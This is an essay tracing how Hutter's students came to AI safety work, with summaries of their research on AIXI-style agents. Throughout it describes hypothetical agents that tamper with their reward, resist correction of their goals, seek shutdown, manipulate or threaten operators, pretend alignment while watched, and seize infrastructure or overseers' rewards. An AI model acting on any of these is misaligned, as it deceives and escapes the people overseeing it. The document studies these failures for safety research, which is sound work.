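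The lack of safety theorems is only weak evidence that Leike wasn't worried about AI early on. In 2018 he advised students to build their research skills before moving into safety, perhaps in the later years of a doctorate, and he thought many people moved too soon. He may have followed this plan himself.

### Leaving theory

Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he moved to experiments because deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, had started to work. DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games from screen images and reached 75 per cent of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Existing theory was of little use for such systems and suggested that they should often fail. Even very simple approximations can break down in an environment with only two states. Researchers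 could make progress faster by building agents and watching what went wrong.

He had begun to accept this before he finished the thesis. In it, he wrote that neural networks easily outperformed programs based on AIXI, and that people should treat AIXI as a description of strong AI and not as a recipe for building it. In 2019, he still found AIXI helpful for thinking about what advanced agents might be like. He said his mistake had been "getting lost in some of the technical details", which matter for publishing papers but carry over less well to real systems.

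Leike's 2019 account simplifies his move from theory to experiments. The interviewer asked whether he had moved to DeepMind and to experiments after his doctorate, and Leike said that was basically right. But a year earlier he had told Wiblin and Harris that he first spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute to concentrate on theory. MIRI (2017) called him a DeepMind researcher when it made him a research adviser in February 2017, so he probably arrived at the institute after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016. If so, AlphaGo didn't immediately persuade him to turn to experiments. The omission is small, but he made it within about three years of the events, so his account of 2012, given seven years afterwards, may be simplified too.

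### Learning the reward

At DeepMind, where Legg and the other two founders had interviewed him, Leike began working on where an agent's reward should come from. AIXI takes the reward as given, but in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Leike, Legg and researchers at OpenAI trained a neural network to supply it. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The network learns to predict these choices and turns its predictions into a reward, which the agent maximises. They used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which most people can recognise but few can perform or define in code.

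This method doesn't use the mathematics of AIXI, but a milder form of the tampering problem returns. In the Atari game *Hero*, a player scores by shooting spiders. One of Leike's agents learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away, so that the shot missed. The network still gave the reward because a hit had looked likely, and the agent kept doing this. The remedy was for a person to keep watching and correct the network, which works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad. For harder tasks, such as designing a computer chip, Leike proposed training helper agents to assess separate features like speed and heat, so that a person could use their reports to judge the whole design. He called this recursive reward modelling, and the obvious risk is that errors in the helpers' judgements accumulate.

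In 2019 Leike described a prototype of aligned AGI that he hoped to build. It would learn a model of its environment, learn a reward from human feedback, and search for the actions that score best. Its structure is close to AIXI's, with a neural network in place of Solomonoff's programs and a learned reward in place of the given one. He wanted to use it for experiments on reward tampering and on agents that interfere with their off switch. If universal AI shaped his approach to safety, this design is the clearest sign of it. But any reinforcement learning course teaches students to picture an agent as a reward maximiser, and the 2017 paper's first author, Paul Christiano, reached the same method without a doctorate on AIXI. Leike has not credited any theorem about AIXI with making him worry.

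After four years at DeepMind, Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021. In 2023 he began co-leading OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, as his old friend Filan noted in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He left in 2024 with complaints about the company's safety culture, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic*. He now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

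His worry has moved further from AIXI since then. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that the task was to distinguish a system that wants to help people from one that only pretends to while they are watching. This problem does not arise for AIXI, because its goal is written in its equation.

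## Tom Everitt and the other Canberra students, 2013 to 2019

Several people around Leike in Canberra also worked with Hutter and wrote about safety. Tom Everitt matters most, because he built his career on asking what an agent will do about its own reward signal, a question that Legg had passed over and Leike had treated only briefly. If studying AIXI gave any student a particular worry, Everitt is the most likely case.

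### Everitt before he turned to safety

Everitt came from mathematics. He wrote a bachelor's thesis on automated theorem proving at Stockholm University in 2010, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, and stayed for a master's. By then his subject was Solomonoff induction. In *Universal Induction and Optimisation*, his March 2013 abstract for a talk on his master's thesis, Everitt (2013) called Solomonoff's method substantial progress on a central problem of science and philosophy.

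The thesis applied the method to optimisation, the search for the best of many options. For example, a searcher might want to find the highest number in 1,000 closed boxes by opening as few as possible. If every arrangement of the numbers is equally likely, the opened boxes reveal nothing about where the high numbers are in the rest, so no search method beats any other on average. Mathematicians call this a No Free Lunch theorem. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, a 2014 conference paper that they put online two years later, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) argued that simple arrangements deserve more weight, as simple programs do in Solomonoff's method. With that weighting, some search methods do better than others, and they proved limits on how much better.

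Like Legg, Everitt had therefore learned the half of the theory without a reward before he went to Hutter. He had an academic reason to go to Canberra, and his work in Stockholm did not deal with the dangers of AI. That omission is only weak evidence about what he believed, since a mathematics student has little reason to mention AI catastrophe in a thesis on search.

By the middle of 2015 Everitt was in Canberra and had published a paper on decision theory with Leike and Hutter. They asked how an agent should choose when it is part of the world it acts on. Someone playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of themselves might treat cooperating as evidence that the copy will cooperate too (evidential decision theory), or might count only what the choice brings about (causal decision theory). The three extended both theories to agents that act many times in a row. MIRI was interested in this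 sort of problem, and Leike had already given a talk on the two theories to a local LessWrong group in June 2014, as announced in *Meetup : Canberra* (2014).

Everitt's first papers on safety appeared in May 2016, a year or more into his doctorate. *Self-modification of policy and utility function in rational agents*, which he wrote with Filan and others, grew out of one of the MIRIx workshops that Leike ran in Canberra. Everitt had known Solomonoff's theory for at least three years when he began to publish on safety, and he began alongside students who already cared about safety. We can't tell from conference papers why he changed subject, and a book such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have mattered as much as the workshop. But the dates fit influence from fellow students better than alarm at the theory itself.

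Working at DeepMind doesn't explain Everitt's turn to AI safety either. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (November 2017), a set of small safety tests for learning agents by Leike, Everitt and others, lists him at both DeepMind and the university. But his first safety papers had come out a year and a half earlier.

### When an agent would change its own goals

Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, claimed in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be reached if the system keeps pursuing it. In the self-modification paper, Everitt and his co-authors found that whether this is true depends on how the agent scores the future.

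An agent that translates documents and expects to score 0.6 under its current goal could rewrite that goal so that everything scores 1.

- A hedonistic agent scores the future by the goal it will have then. Rewriting gives 1, which beats 0.6, so it rewrites.
- An ignorant agent uses its present goal but overlooks the fact that a new goal would change its behaviour. It predicts 0.6 either way and may rewrite the goal by accident.
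- A realistic agent uses its present goal and foresees that its rewritten self would stop translating. Rewriting scores 0, so it leaves the goal alone.

The possibility of self-modification is harmless only for the realistic agent, and "harmless" here just means that the agent keeps the goal it has. At least for ideal agents, the result settles the argument in the 2011 discussion thread about whether a value learner would tamper with its own calculator. But an agent that refuses to change its goal because the change would score badly by its current goal will refuse for the same reason when its designers discover that they gave it the wrong one.

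### Learning values from a reward

In the same month, Everitt and Hutter's "Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning" proposed a remedy for reward tampering. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about what its owner values, much as in Dewey's scheme, instead of maximising it. This creates a new incentive for the agent to forge that evidence.

A gardening robot assigns equal probability to a short hedge being worth 1 or 0 to its owner. If it plans to cut the hedge and wait for the owner's verdict, it predicts either value with equal probability, so it scores the plan at 0.5. If it plans to cut the hedge and press the reward button itself, it predicts that it will see a 1 and treat that as proof that the owner likes short hedges, so it scores the plan at 1.

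Everitt and Hutter's rule forbids any action for which the robot's model of the world and its beliefs about the owner give different forecasts of the reward. Pressing the button is forbidden because the model predicts a reward of 1 for certain, while the beliefs predict a reward of 1 only half the time. For the actions that remain, the robot expects its later beliefs to match its current ones on average, so it can't raise a plan's score by rigging the evidence. The idea is attractive because the designers don't need to list the forbidden tricks in advance.

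This depends on the robot's forecasts, though. A robot that doesn't yet understand the wiring may press the button without knowing its effect and believe what it sees. Someone also has to supply the initial beliefs about values, and the paper makes no progress on that problem beyond Dewey's work.

### A robot in the shower

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) was a paper by Everitt, Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It drops the assumption that the agent understands what is wrong with its reward. Each situation has a true reward and an observed reward, which sometimes differ, and the agent sees only the observed one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest reading.

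Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower. The robot would see this reading in two possible worlds. In the first, standing in the shower is the most useful thing it can do, and in the second it is useless and the sensor is broken. More experience won't tell the robot which world it is in. If it goes in, it loses everything in the second world, and if it stays out, it loses in the first. The paper proves that, without some assumption about which readings to trust, no agent can bring its worst-case loss below half of the largest possible loss. The authors called this a No Free Lunch theorem, a kind of result Everitt had written his master's thesis on.

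It seems as if it ought to help to know that nearly all the readings are honest. For a reward maximiser it hardly does, because the maximiser goes looking for the highest reading and the broken sensor is where it finds one. Let there be 100 places in the house, with only the shower corrupt and its true reward 0. Ten places read 0.9 or more, the shower among them. The maximiser stands in the shower and earns 0. A robot that picks one of the ten at random and stays there has nine chances in ten of a true reward of at least 0.9, so it can expect at least

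$$\tfrac{9}{10}\times 0.9=0.81$$

The method, called quantilisation, came from Jessica Taylor of MIRI, who also worked with Leike. In general, if q of n places are corrupt and good places are common enough, the robot is guaranteed an average of at least (1 − √(q/n))². With 20 corrupt places in 100, the guarantee falls to about 0.31.

Better information helps the robot more than caution does. If the robot can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, such as the kitchen and the hall, it no longer has to rely only on a broken sensor in the shower. When at most q places are corrupt, 2q + 1 independent reports are enough, because most of them will be uncorrupted, so three reports are enough for one corrupt place. A person who watches the robot and judges its behaviour from outside is another such source. The paper therefore gives a theoretical argument for learning from people's judgements,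 which Leike and Legg were trying out at DeepMind that same year. The argument is only partial, because people can be fooled about many places at once.

These proofs use the ordinary framework of reinforcement learning, with a finite number of situations, instead of AIXI. All that remains of universal AI is the habit of asking what the best possible agent would do with a signal its designers took for granted.

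### The 2018 review

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) opened by crediting the concern about AGI to Bostrom. It then used Hutter's theory for much of its account of what an AGI would be. It adopted Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and concluded from it that people should expect to lose a conflict with a machine that is better than they are at reaching goals almost everywhere. Legg had made nearly the same point at the end of his thesis.

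Most of the work derived from AIXI appears in the review's part on designing safer agents, which collects results on self-modification, corrupted rewards and interruption. These were a good share of the young field's formal results. The review's list of problems comes largely from elsewhere, including the research agendas of MIRI and other groups, and includes problems that universal AI does little to address, such as security and the effects of AI on society.

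One problem on the list does arise only in universal AI. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the human preferences paper with Leike, argued that Solomonoff's weights might be malign. Some short programs describe whole worlds, and some of those worlds contain intelligent beings. If these beings realised that somebody was using such programs to make decisions, they might arrange for their own program to predict well for a long time and then mislead that person. A student could only meet this danger by taking Solomonoff induction seriously, so it is a fair test of whether the mathematics frightened people. Everitt and his co-authors gave it a few sentences in their review, where they called the argument intricate and left open whether it would matter for any practical agent.

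In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Everitt wrote that human society would probably lose a conflict with a system much more intelligent than itself. He also concluded that reinforcement learning as designed at the time was unsafe to scale up to human level, though he thought fairly modest changes might deal with many of the problems. The first belief was widely shared by then. The second centres on the reward signal, and it owes more to AIXI theory than any other worry Hutter's students had put in writing up to that point. Everitt's training in the theory explains rather well what he worried about, but it is much less clear whether it explains why he worried at all.

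### Incentives at DeepMind

At DeepMind, Everitt replaced the long equations with diagrams. A causal influence diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for what it is trying to maximise, and nodes for whatever lies between, with arrows from causes to effects. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, recalls talking with Everitt about causal models at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2019. According to FHI, the two founded a working group on the subject in late 2020. Everitt's interest began earlier. He and Leike had drawn causal graphs in their 2015 decision theory paper, and "causal graphs" is a keyword of a report on misaligned agents by Everitt and Hutter (2018). So Leike's talk to the LessWrong group may have influenced Everitt's research for longer than any theorem about AIXI, though nobody can show that from the dates alone.

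*Agent Incentives*, a 2021 paper by Everitt, Carey, Legg and others, contains the best-known result. For example, a system might choose which posts to show people so as to maximise clicks. The posts affect people's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so a diagram of these effects has a path of arrows from the decision through the opinions to the goal. The system may gain by changing opinions if such a path exists, but it can't have that incentive without one, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. The designers could cut the path, and so remove the incentive, by rewarding the system for the clicks they would predict from people's original opinions.

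Everitt then returned to his old subject in this form with Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Krakovna. Their *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* separates tampering with the rule that computes the reward from tampering with the information the rule receives. One remedy for the first is to judge future events by the present reward rule, as the realistic agent of 2016 did. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes the broader purpose as understanding when training gives agents a reason to avoid correction or manipulate users. The difficulty is that somebody has to draw the diagram correctly, and a large language model doesn't come with one. Carey's thesis discusses where these diagrams succeed and fail as a picture of AI safety.

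More recently Everitt has asked what a capable agent must contain. A 2024 paper by Jonathan Richens and Everitt, listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group, shows that an agent that copes with changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model of them. "General Agents Contain World Models" (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, shows something similar for agents that can pursue many different goals, and the proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. For example, an agent might be offered two goals: that an action succeed at most k times in 100 tries, or that it succeed more often than that. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, it must in effect put the action's chance of success at about 30 per cent. Everitt (2025) remarked that generalising across tasks turned out to need less causal knowledge than coping with change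 does. Hutter had built a model of the environment into AIXI by definition, 25 years before his former student Everitt helped prove that a broad enough agent must have one.

In 2025, Everitt and his co-authors also tested language models in "Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models". They used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then compared this with what it achieved on the whole task. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities for the goal they were given. An AIXI would score perfectly on this test, so arguments about ideal maximisers applied only loosely to the models of that year.

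### Daniel Filan and the LessWrong group

Daniel Filan was taking part in LessWrong before he published anything with Hutter. On 12 February 2014 a group of the site's readers met in the university's computer science building and joined the computing students' weekly board games night. Solvent (2014) posted the invitation, *Meetup : Inaugural Canberra meetup*, for an unnamed friend who had until then only read the site. JGWeissman (2011) had advertised an earlier meetup, in *Meetup : Canberra Meetup Saturday November 5th*, more than two years before. The unnamed friend may well have been Filan, who was the e-mail contact for the second meeting two weeks later. His notice, *Second Canberra Meetup* (Filan, 2014), said the members would play paranoid debating, in which a group tries to agree on an estimate while one member secretly tries to mislead the others.

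Filan then worked with Leike and Hutter on speed priors, versions of Solomonoff's weights that also penalise programs for running slowly. In a 2016 paper, they proved that one such prior predicts well whenever the data come from a process that is reasonably quick to compute, but that its predictions can still take an enormous amount of time to calculate. The paper has no direct bearing on safety. The self-modification paper with Everitt appeared the same year.

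After that he went to Berkeley for a doctorate at CHAI, a centre for research on AI that stays under human control. By the summer of 2018 he was teaching alignment to about 30 students at a summer school, and he had spent part of June and July discussing it with MIRI's researchers (CHAI, 2018). In December 2020 he started AXRP, a podcast on catastrophic risk from AI. He finished the doctorate in 2024 and worked on risk assessment at METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do. He has since left METR (METR, *Daniel Filan*).

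Filan is the best case for selection among the four. The evidence isn't conclusive, because he could have organised a LessWrong group without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he may have liked the games. But it counts for more than Legg's subscription to the Extropians list, because by 2014 AI risk was one of the main subjects readers associated with LessWrong and its founder, Yudkowsky. Filan also influenced Leike, who was interested in AGI safety first but got some of his reading from the younger Filan.

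Interest passed between the group and the theory in both directions. In April 2015 someone named Jan, surely Leike, introduced the members to Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The announcement, *Canberra* (2015), began with a person who has seen only black ravens and wonders what colour the rest are, and it said that no mathematics would be needed. Any listener who later studied with Hutter would already have been a LessWrong reader.

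In August 2014 a member of the group called Buck, back from half a year in San Francisco, introduced the others to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good (*Canberra* (2014)). This was probably Buck Shlegeris, who later led the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and isn't known for any work on AIXI. If it was him, he offers a rough comparison case, because he went from those evenings into AI safety without Hutter's training. That suggests the group's company could be enough to lead someone into the field.

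### John Aslanides and Jarryd Martin

According to his website, John Aslanides graduated in physics in 2012 with a thesis on how people learn physics, then worked on signal processing for LIGO, the project that looks for gravitational waves, and in 2015 on a social network for open letters of gratitude. In March 2016 he began a master's project with Leike and Hutter. Leike had already left for Oxford and supervised him over Skype, early in the morning.

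Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small versions of AIXI and its relatives that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent searches a ten-by-ten maze for a dispenser that gives rewards. The maze also has a tile that lets the agent alter itself so that everything it perceives is maximally rewarding. The agent plans six steps ahead, and at first it looks for the dispenser. Once the tile is within six steps, it heads straight there, and afterwards it does nothing useful because "every action is bliss". In this working example of the delusion box, the agent looked well behaved until the shortcut came within its planning range, a detail that the 2011 proofs don't bring out.

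He does not seem to have built it out of fear. It is one of many experiments, which also include agents that become hooked on random noise, and none of the four purposes he gave for the software is about safety. The introduction begins "What a time to be alive!" Still, the people around him were putting him in touch with those who worried about AI. Everitt introduced him by e-mail to contacts in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Future of Life Institute paid for his trip to a week-long rationality workshop in Berkeley.

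Aslanides joined DeepMind in 2017 and at first worked on exploration, a main theme of his thesis. He and Everitt were still teaching the theory together in July 2018, when they gave a tutorial on optimal behaviour in an unknown environment (Aslanides and Everitt, 2018, *AIXI Tutorial Part II*). His name did not appear on well-known safety papers until 2022. One of these was "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models", in which one model generates questions meant to provoke harmful answers from another. Later sorting best explains this order of events. The theory and his friends helped him get to a laboratory where, five years later, safety had become a large part of the work on language models.

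Jarryd Martin was probably the "Jarryd" whom Aslanides thanked as a lab partner and expected to see as chief executive of DeepMind. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) draws on the gap in Solomonoff's weights that Legg had studied in his master's thesis. The gap is the share that belongs to programs that print nothing more, and the paper interprets it as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which its reward is always 0.

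If an agent can't die, subtracting 1 from every reward changes none of its choices, because all its plans lose the same amount. If it can die, the subtraction can make it prefer death. An agent that receives 0.6 per cycle prefers living to death, which has a reward of 0. After the subtraction it receives −0.4 per cycle, so it looks for a way to die. A designer who wanted a machine that doesn't resist being switched off might try negative rewards, but would then have to worry about what the machine might do to get itself switched off. The longer a mortal agent lives, the more confident it also becomes that it will survive, because each new cycle rules out programs that would have stopped by then.

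Everitt co-wrote Martin's paper on death less than a month after his own first safety papers, so he may have suggested the subject. Martin's next paper with Everitt and Hutter, in 2017, was about how an agent should explore and did not address safety. Two papers are too little evidence to tell whether Martin was worried about AI before he came to Canberra, became worried there, or was simply interested in how to define death.

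## Students who came after AI safety had become a field, 2018 to 2026

In 2016 a worried student in Canberra had Leike's workshops, a few like-minded friends and a supervisor willing to co-author safety papers. Within about three years such a student could also find funding. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, picked seven doctoral students in machine learning from more than 180 applicants and recommended about $1.1 million for them over five years, or roughly $157,000 each. The University of Oxford's *Engineering Science DPhil student selected as AI Fellow* gives the students' interest in AI's long-term, large-scale impacts as one reason they were chosen. From 2019 the Future of Humanity Institute offered up to eight full doctoral scholarships for research on humanity's long-term prospects, and computer scientists could apply, according to the University of Oxford's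 *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that studying universal AI always makes a quarter of unworried students worried. If 5 students in every 100 arrive worried, about 24 more become worried by studying it, so only about one worried graduate in six was worried at the start. If 40 in every 100 arrive worried, 15 more become worried, and nearly three in four worried graduates were worried at the start. So even if the theory's effect stayed the same, a worried graduate of 2020 is much more likely than one of 2008 to have arrived worried.

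The same change makes it harder to show that worry drew anyone to AIXI in particular, because worried students were no longer rare elsewhere in AI.

### Michael Cohen

Michael K. Cohen took a master's degree at the Australian National University and a doctorate at Oxford. He has worked on making AIXI-like agents safe for at least as long as any other student of Hutter's. *The Loss of Control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), a talk announcement, lists his current posts as postdoctoral researcher at CHAI in Berkeley and scientific adviser to LawZero, a non-profit safety laboratory.

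On his Future of Life Institute page, Michael Cohen explains why he cares about AI existential safety. He writes that advanced agents that plan far ahead in an unknown environment are likely to interfere with any physical system meant to inform them about their goal, and that this would probably lead to the extinction of biological life. This is the tampering argument, so the content of his worry comes from universal AI far more clearly than Legg's or Leike's does. But he gave this answer at Oxford, after his time in Canberra, so we can't tell from it whether he already had a vague fear of AI when he arrived in Canberra.

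Cohen's early papers are slightly more informative. His papers from 2019 already include a design for an agent that would not seek power, along with a purely theoretical paper on exploration. Everitt, by contrast, turned to safety years after learning the theory. This fits the idea that Cohen was worried about AI before he chose the theory, but Hutter's group was already doing safety research by then, and a newcomer could simply have joined that work.

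### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) starts from the danger that AIXI would take over the world to secure its reward, if it could. The paper proposes an alternative, Boxed Myopic AI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts in episodes and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens.

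Suppose that 40 cycles of an episode remain and honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, or 24 in total. The agent could instead persuade the operator to leave and build a machine that holds down the reward button forever. If the operator leaves after 10 cycles, the agent collects only 6, because anything the machine does comes too late to count. An intelligent agent would understand how its words might change the world outside, but it would have no reason to use that knowledge.

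The room does not make the agent honest. The agent could still flatter or threaten the operator for a higher score before the door opens, and it would be indifferent to any harm its advice did afterwards.

The proof also has to deal with an agent that misunderstands its reward. "The reward is what the operator types in this room" fits the agent's experience, but so might "the reward depends on what happens outside after the operator leaves". An agent that believed the second would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and his co-authors therefore gave less initial weight to models that need more working memory. They assumed that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and that any accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true one. If each extra unit of memory halves a model's weight, a model that needs 20 more units than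 the true one starts with about a millionth of its weight. The memory assumption is plausible, since tracking the world takes more memory than tracking one room, but nobody can check it for the real world. The argument also requires the physical barrier to hold.

"Asymptotically" in the title means the guarantee applies only in the long run. Cohen suspected that the agent would be unambitious throughout its life, and he offered prizes to readers who found errors or improved the assumptions. A commenter on his post about the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, doubted that the agent was competitive. It compares every possible sequence of actions, so an episode with 30 two-way choices requires about a billion evaluations, and the commenter bet that a billion people would do at least as well. Cohen replied that he obviously hadn't solved how to make general intelligence practical, and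 that a more selective search would replace the exhaustive one.

In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, he said that people could build such an agent, but conceded that its isolation would make it inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't deal with the economy at high speed.

### The 2022 argument

In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and the Oxford machine learning professor Michael Osborne published "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward". Cohen explained its central thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The box removes the problem of deciding what is good, which many people consider the hardest part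 of alignment.

The agent doesn't yet know whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it has about 1,000 cycles left and normally earns a reward of 0.7 in each. If the trick works, it gains 0.3 per cycle, or about 300 in total. If the trick fails, it loses 0.7. The test is therefore worth trying if the agent thinks the chance of success is more than about 1 in 430. If the paper works, the agent has a reason to protect it from anyone who might take it away.

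Ring and Orseau had reached a similar result for AIXI-like agents in 2011. The 2022 paper set out conditions that any agent might meet, whatever its design. In Cohen's summary for the Center for AI Policy, they are roughly these:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information that is worth more than it costs.
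- It does not rule out in advance that interfering with its inputs would bring high reward.
- Experimenting with those inputs is not extremely costly.
- Some course of action available to it would succeed in taking over human infrastructure.

Cohen concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take over, and probably cause human extinction as a side effect. He said the argument doesn't show which agents people are likely to build. The third condition is the easiest to dispute. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they wanted, and Cohen accepted that the condition is much less plausible for humans. He thought nobody understood the brain well enough to explain the difference, so it's unclear whether a trained network would be more like a person.

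When the paper appeared, Cohen wrote that Bostrom, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others had already argued that advanced AI threatens humanity. He said that he and his co-authors reached the same conclusion but noted the assumptions on which it depends (message quoted in Kulkarni, 2022, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*). Cohen thus presented the theory as a way to state an existing worry precisely.

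In January 2023 he and Osborne gave evidence to the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* quoted his warning that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He compared the agent to a dog that has learned to work for treats and then finds the treat cupboard.

### What the argument led him to do

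*Michael Cohen* of LawZero says he spends most of his research looking for agents that violate the assumptions of his own argument. The boxed agent is one, because it doesn't consider outcomes after the episode ends. Another is a pessimistic agent, which judges a plan by the worst plausible hypothesis instead of averaging over the plausible ones. He and Hutter published a version of the pessimistic agent in 2020.

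Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to make AIXI cautious. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for large negative rewards. Suppose its usual work brings 0.8 per cycle, and it gives an untried scheme a 99 per cent chance of bringing 1 and a 1 per cent chance of bringing −100. The scheme's expected reward is −0.01, so the agent declines it. An ordinary AIXI whose prior allowed nothing below 0 would value the scheme at 0.99 and go ahead. If the agent expects too little reward from even its best plan, a trusted mentor, who might be a person or another program, takes over until the agent's expectations recover.

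Leike had shown that fear of "hell" can leave AIXI stuck in a bad habit forever. Ebtekar and Cohen used the same fear to keep their agent out of trouble, and relied on mentors to keep it from getting stuck. At random moments the agent hands control to a mentor and learns from what happens. The chance of a handover falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step one million. They proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also proved that the agent's own planning never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. These guarantees are only as good as the mentors, and the agent, like AIXI, cannot be computed.

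Cohen's approach has also led him to disagree with Leike, whose thesis was on closely related mathematics, about one of the main proposals for controlling advanced AI. OpenAI's superalignment team, which Leike co-led, worked mainly on having weaker AI systems help people oversee stronger ones. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this would fail for agents trained by reward, because a sufficiently capable one could seize control and set the reward of all its overseers to the maximum.

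Cohen is less worried about systems that only imitate people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) rejected six arguments that such systems could cause human extinction, including Christiano's argument that Solomonoff's weights might be malign. Specialists in the theory would be unlikely to write such a paper if it simply made people more afraid. In Cohen's case, the theory seems to have focused his fear on long-term reward maximisers.

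He favours a ban on those systems above a certain level of capability until somebody finds a way to make them safe. In his 2026 talk announcement, he wrote that the known remedies seem to unavoidably make systems less capable, so countries would have to cooperate to prevent a race to the bottom. Legg had faced the same race in 2008 and concluded that he should help build the first powerful AGI safely.

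### Cole Wyeth, Elliot Catt and David Quarel

Cole Wyeth is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, supervised by Ming Li and advised by Hutter. In a March 2026 post, *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, he wrote that researchers in universal AI generally take the risk of extinction seriously, but that he wasn't sure whether the subject made them worried or attracted worried people. If he had to guess, he wrote, it attracted them.

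Wyeth knows many of the people concerned, so his guess is useful, but it isn't based on a count. His own history is less clear-cut. In his profile, *Cole Wyeth*, he describes research on universal AI, an attempt to interest cognitive scientists in it, and a hobby of building robots. He adds that since mid-2025 he has considered it more important to publish safety research quickly than to succeed academically, because he thinks AGI could arrive within a few years, though he puts the chance below 50 per cent.

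The speed of progress elsewhere in AI, rather than any theorem, seems to have changed his priorities. According to the July 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs, which he founded, he was moving from curiosity-driven theory to direct safety research, partly because his earlier view of the limits of language models had led to bad predictions. He had also lost a bet to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about the length of tasks AI could complete. He may well have worried before 2025, though, since he was an active member of LessWrong.

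Elliot Catt's papers show that work on the theory could itself reveal a danger. In 2019 he, Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that explores enough to become optimal in any computable environment. In 2021 they proved that every agent with such a guarantee must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including any that would destroy it. This strengthened Leike's warning about traps and is one reason Cohen's later agents leave exploration to mentors. Someone who wanted only to perfect AIXI could have found this result, but it would have mattered just as much to someone who feared AI.

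Catt and David Quarel wrote the 2024 textbook with Hutter. Neither is known to have explained publicly why he chose universal AI. The book has a chapter on safety, but it covers the whole subject, so co-writing it is little evidence of their motives. They should count as unknown rather than be added to the list of students who went into safety.

The theory did come first for at least one safety researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who was not a student of Hutter's. She has said that her interest began as curiosity, when she came across papers about AGI by Schmidhuber and Hutter that did not discuss risk. She was drawn to the mathematics.

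### Whether AIXI resembles today's systems

A worried student in 2026 can choose from many other methods, few of which start from a machine that nobody can build. One reader of Wyeth's post, who otherwise liked AIXI, objected that it leaves out inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the goal its developers trained it on, because AIXI's goal is fixed by its equation. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that rewards shape a network's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal. If he is right, Cohen's argument may not apply to the systems that companies are training.

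Other critics say that the theory misrepresents what reward is for. Developers use reward to communicate what they want, and they mostly train on short tasks with a reward channel that is hard to tamper with. The theory instead describes an agent that tries to collect reward over a lifetime, so these critics are not surprised that the agent ignores what developers want.

Wyeth replied that the resemblance has grown. A language model begins as a mostly opaque predictor, much like the one inside AIXI, and companies then train it with rewards, which account for a growing share of its ability. He expected companies to run models on tasks lasting weeks and to keep updating them during the work, which would make them even more like AIXI. Cohen had been more cautious in 2024, when he called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" whose strength came from imitating human text and which was not yet much of a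 reward maximiser.

On inner alignment, Wyeth considered a network that seeks reward until 2027 and then pursues another goal. He asked why the new year would change the network's goal without also damaging its abilities. A network that generalises well enough to be dangerous might also generalise well enough to keep seeking reward. This answers only part of the objection. A network that wanted people's approval, and never cared about reward itself, would behave the same way as long as approval and reward went together, and its abilities wouldn't reveal the difference. Wyeth admitted that he was still confused about some of these cases.

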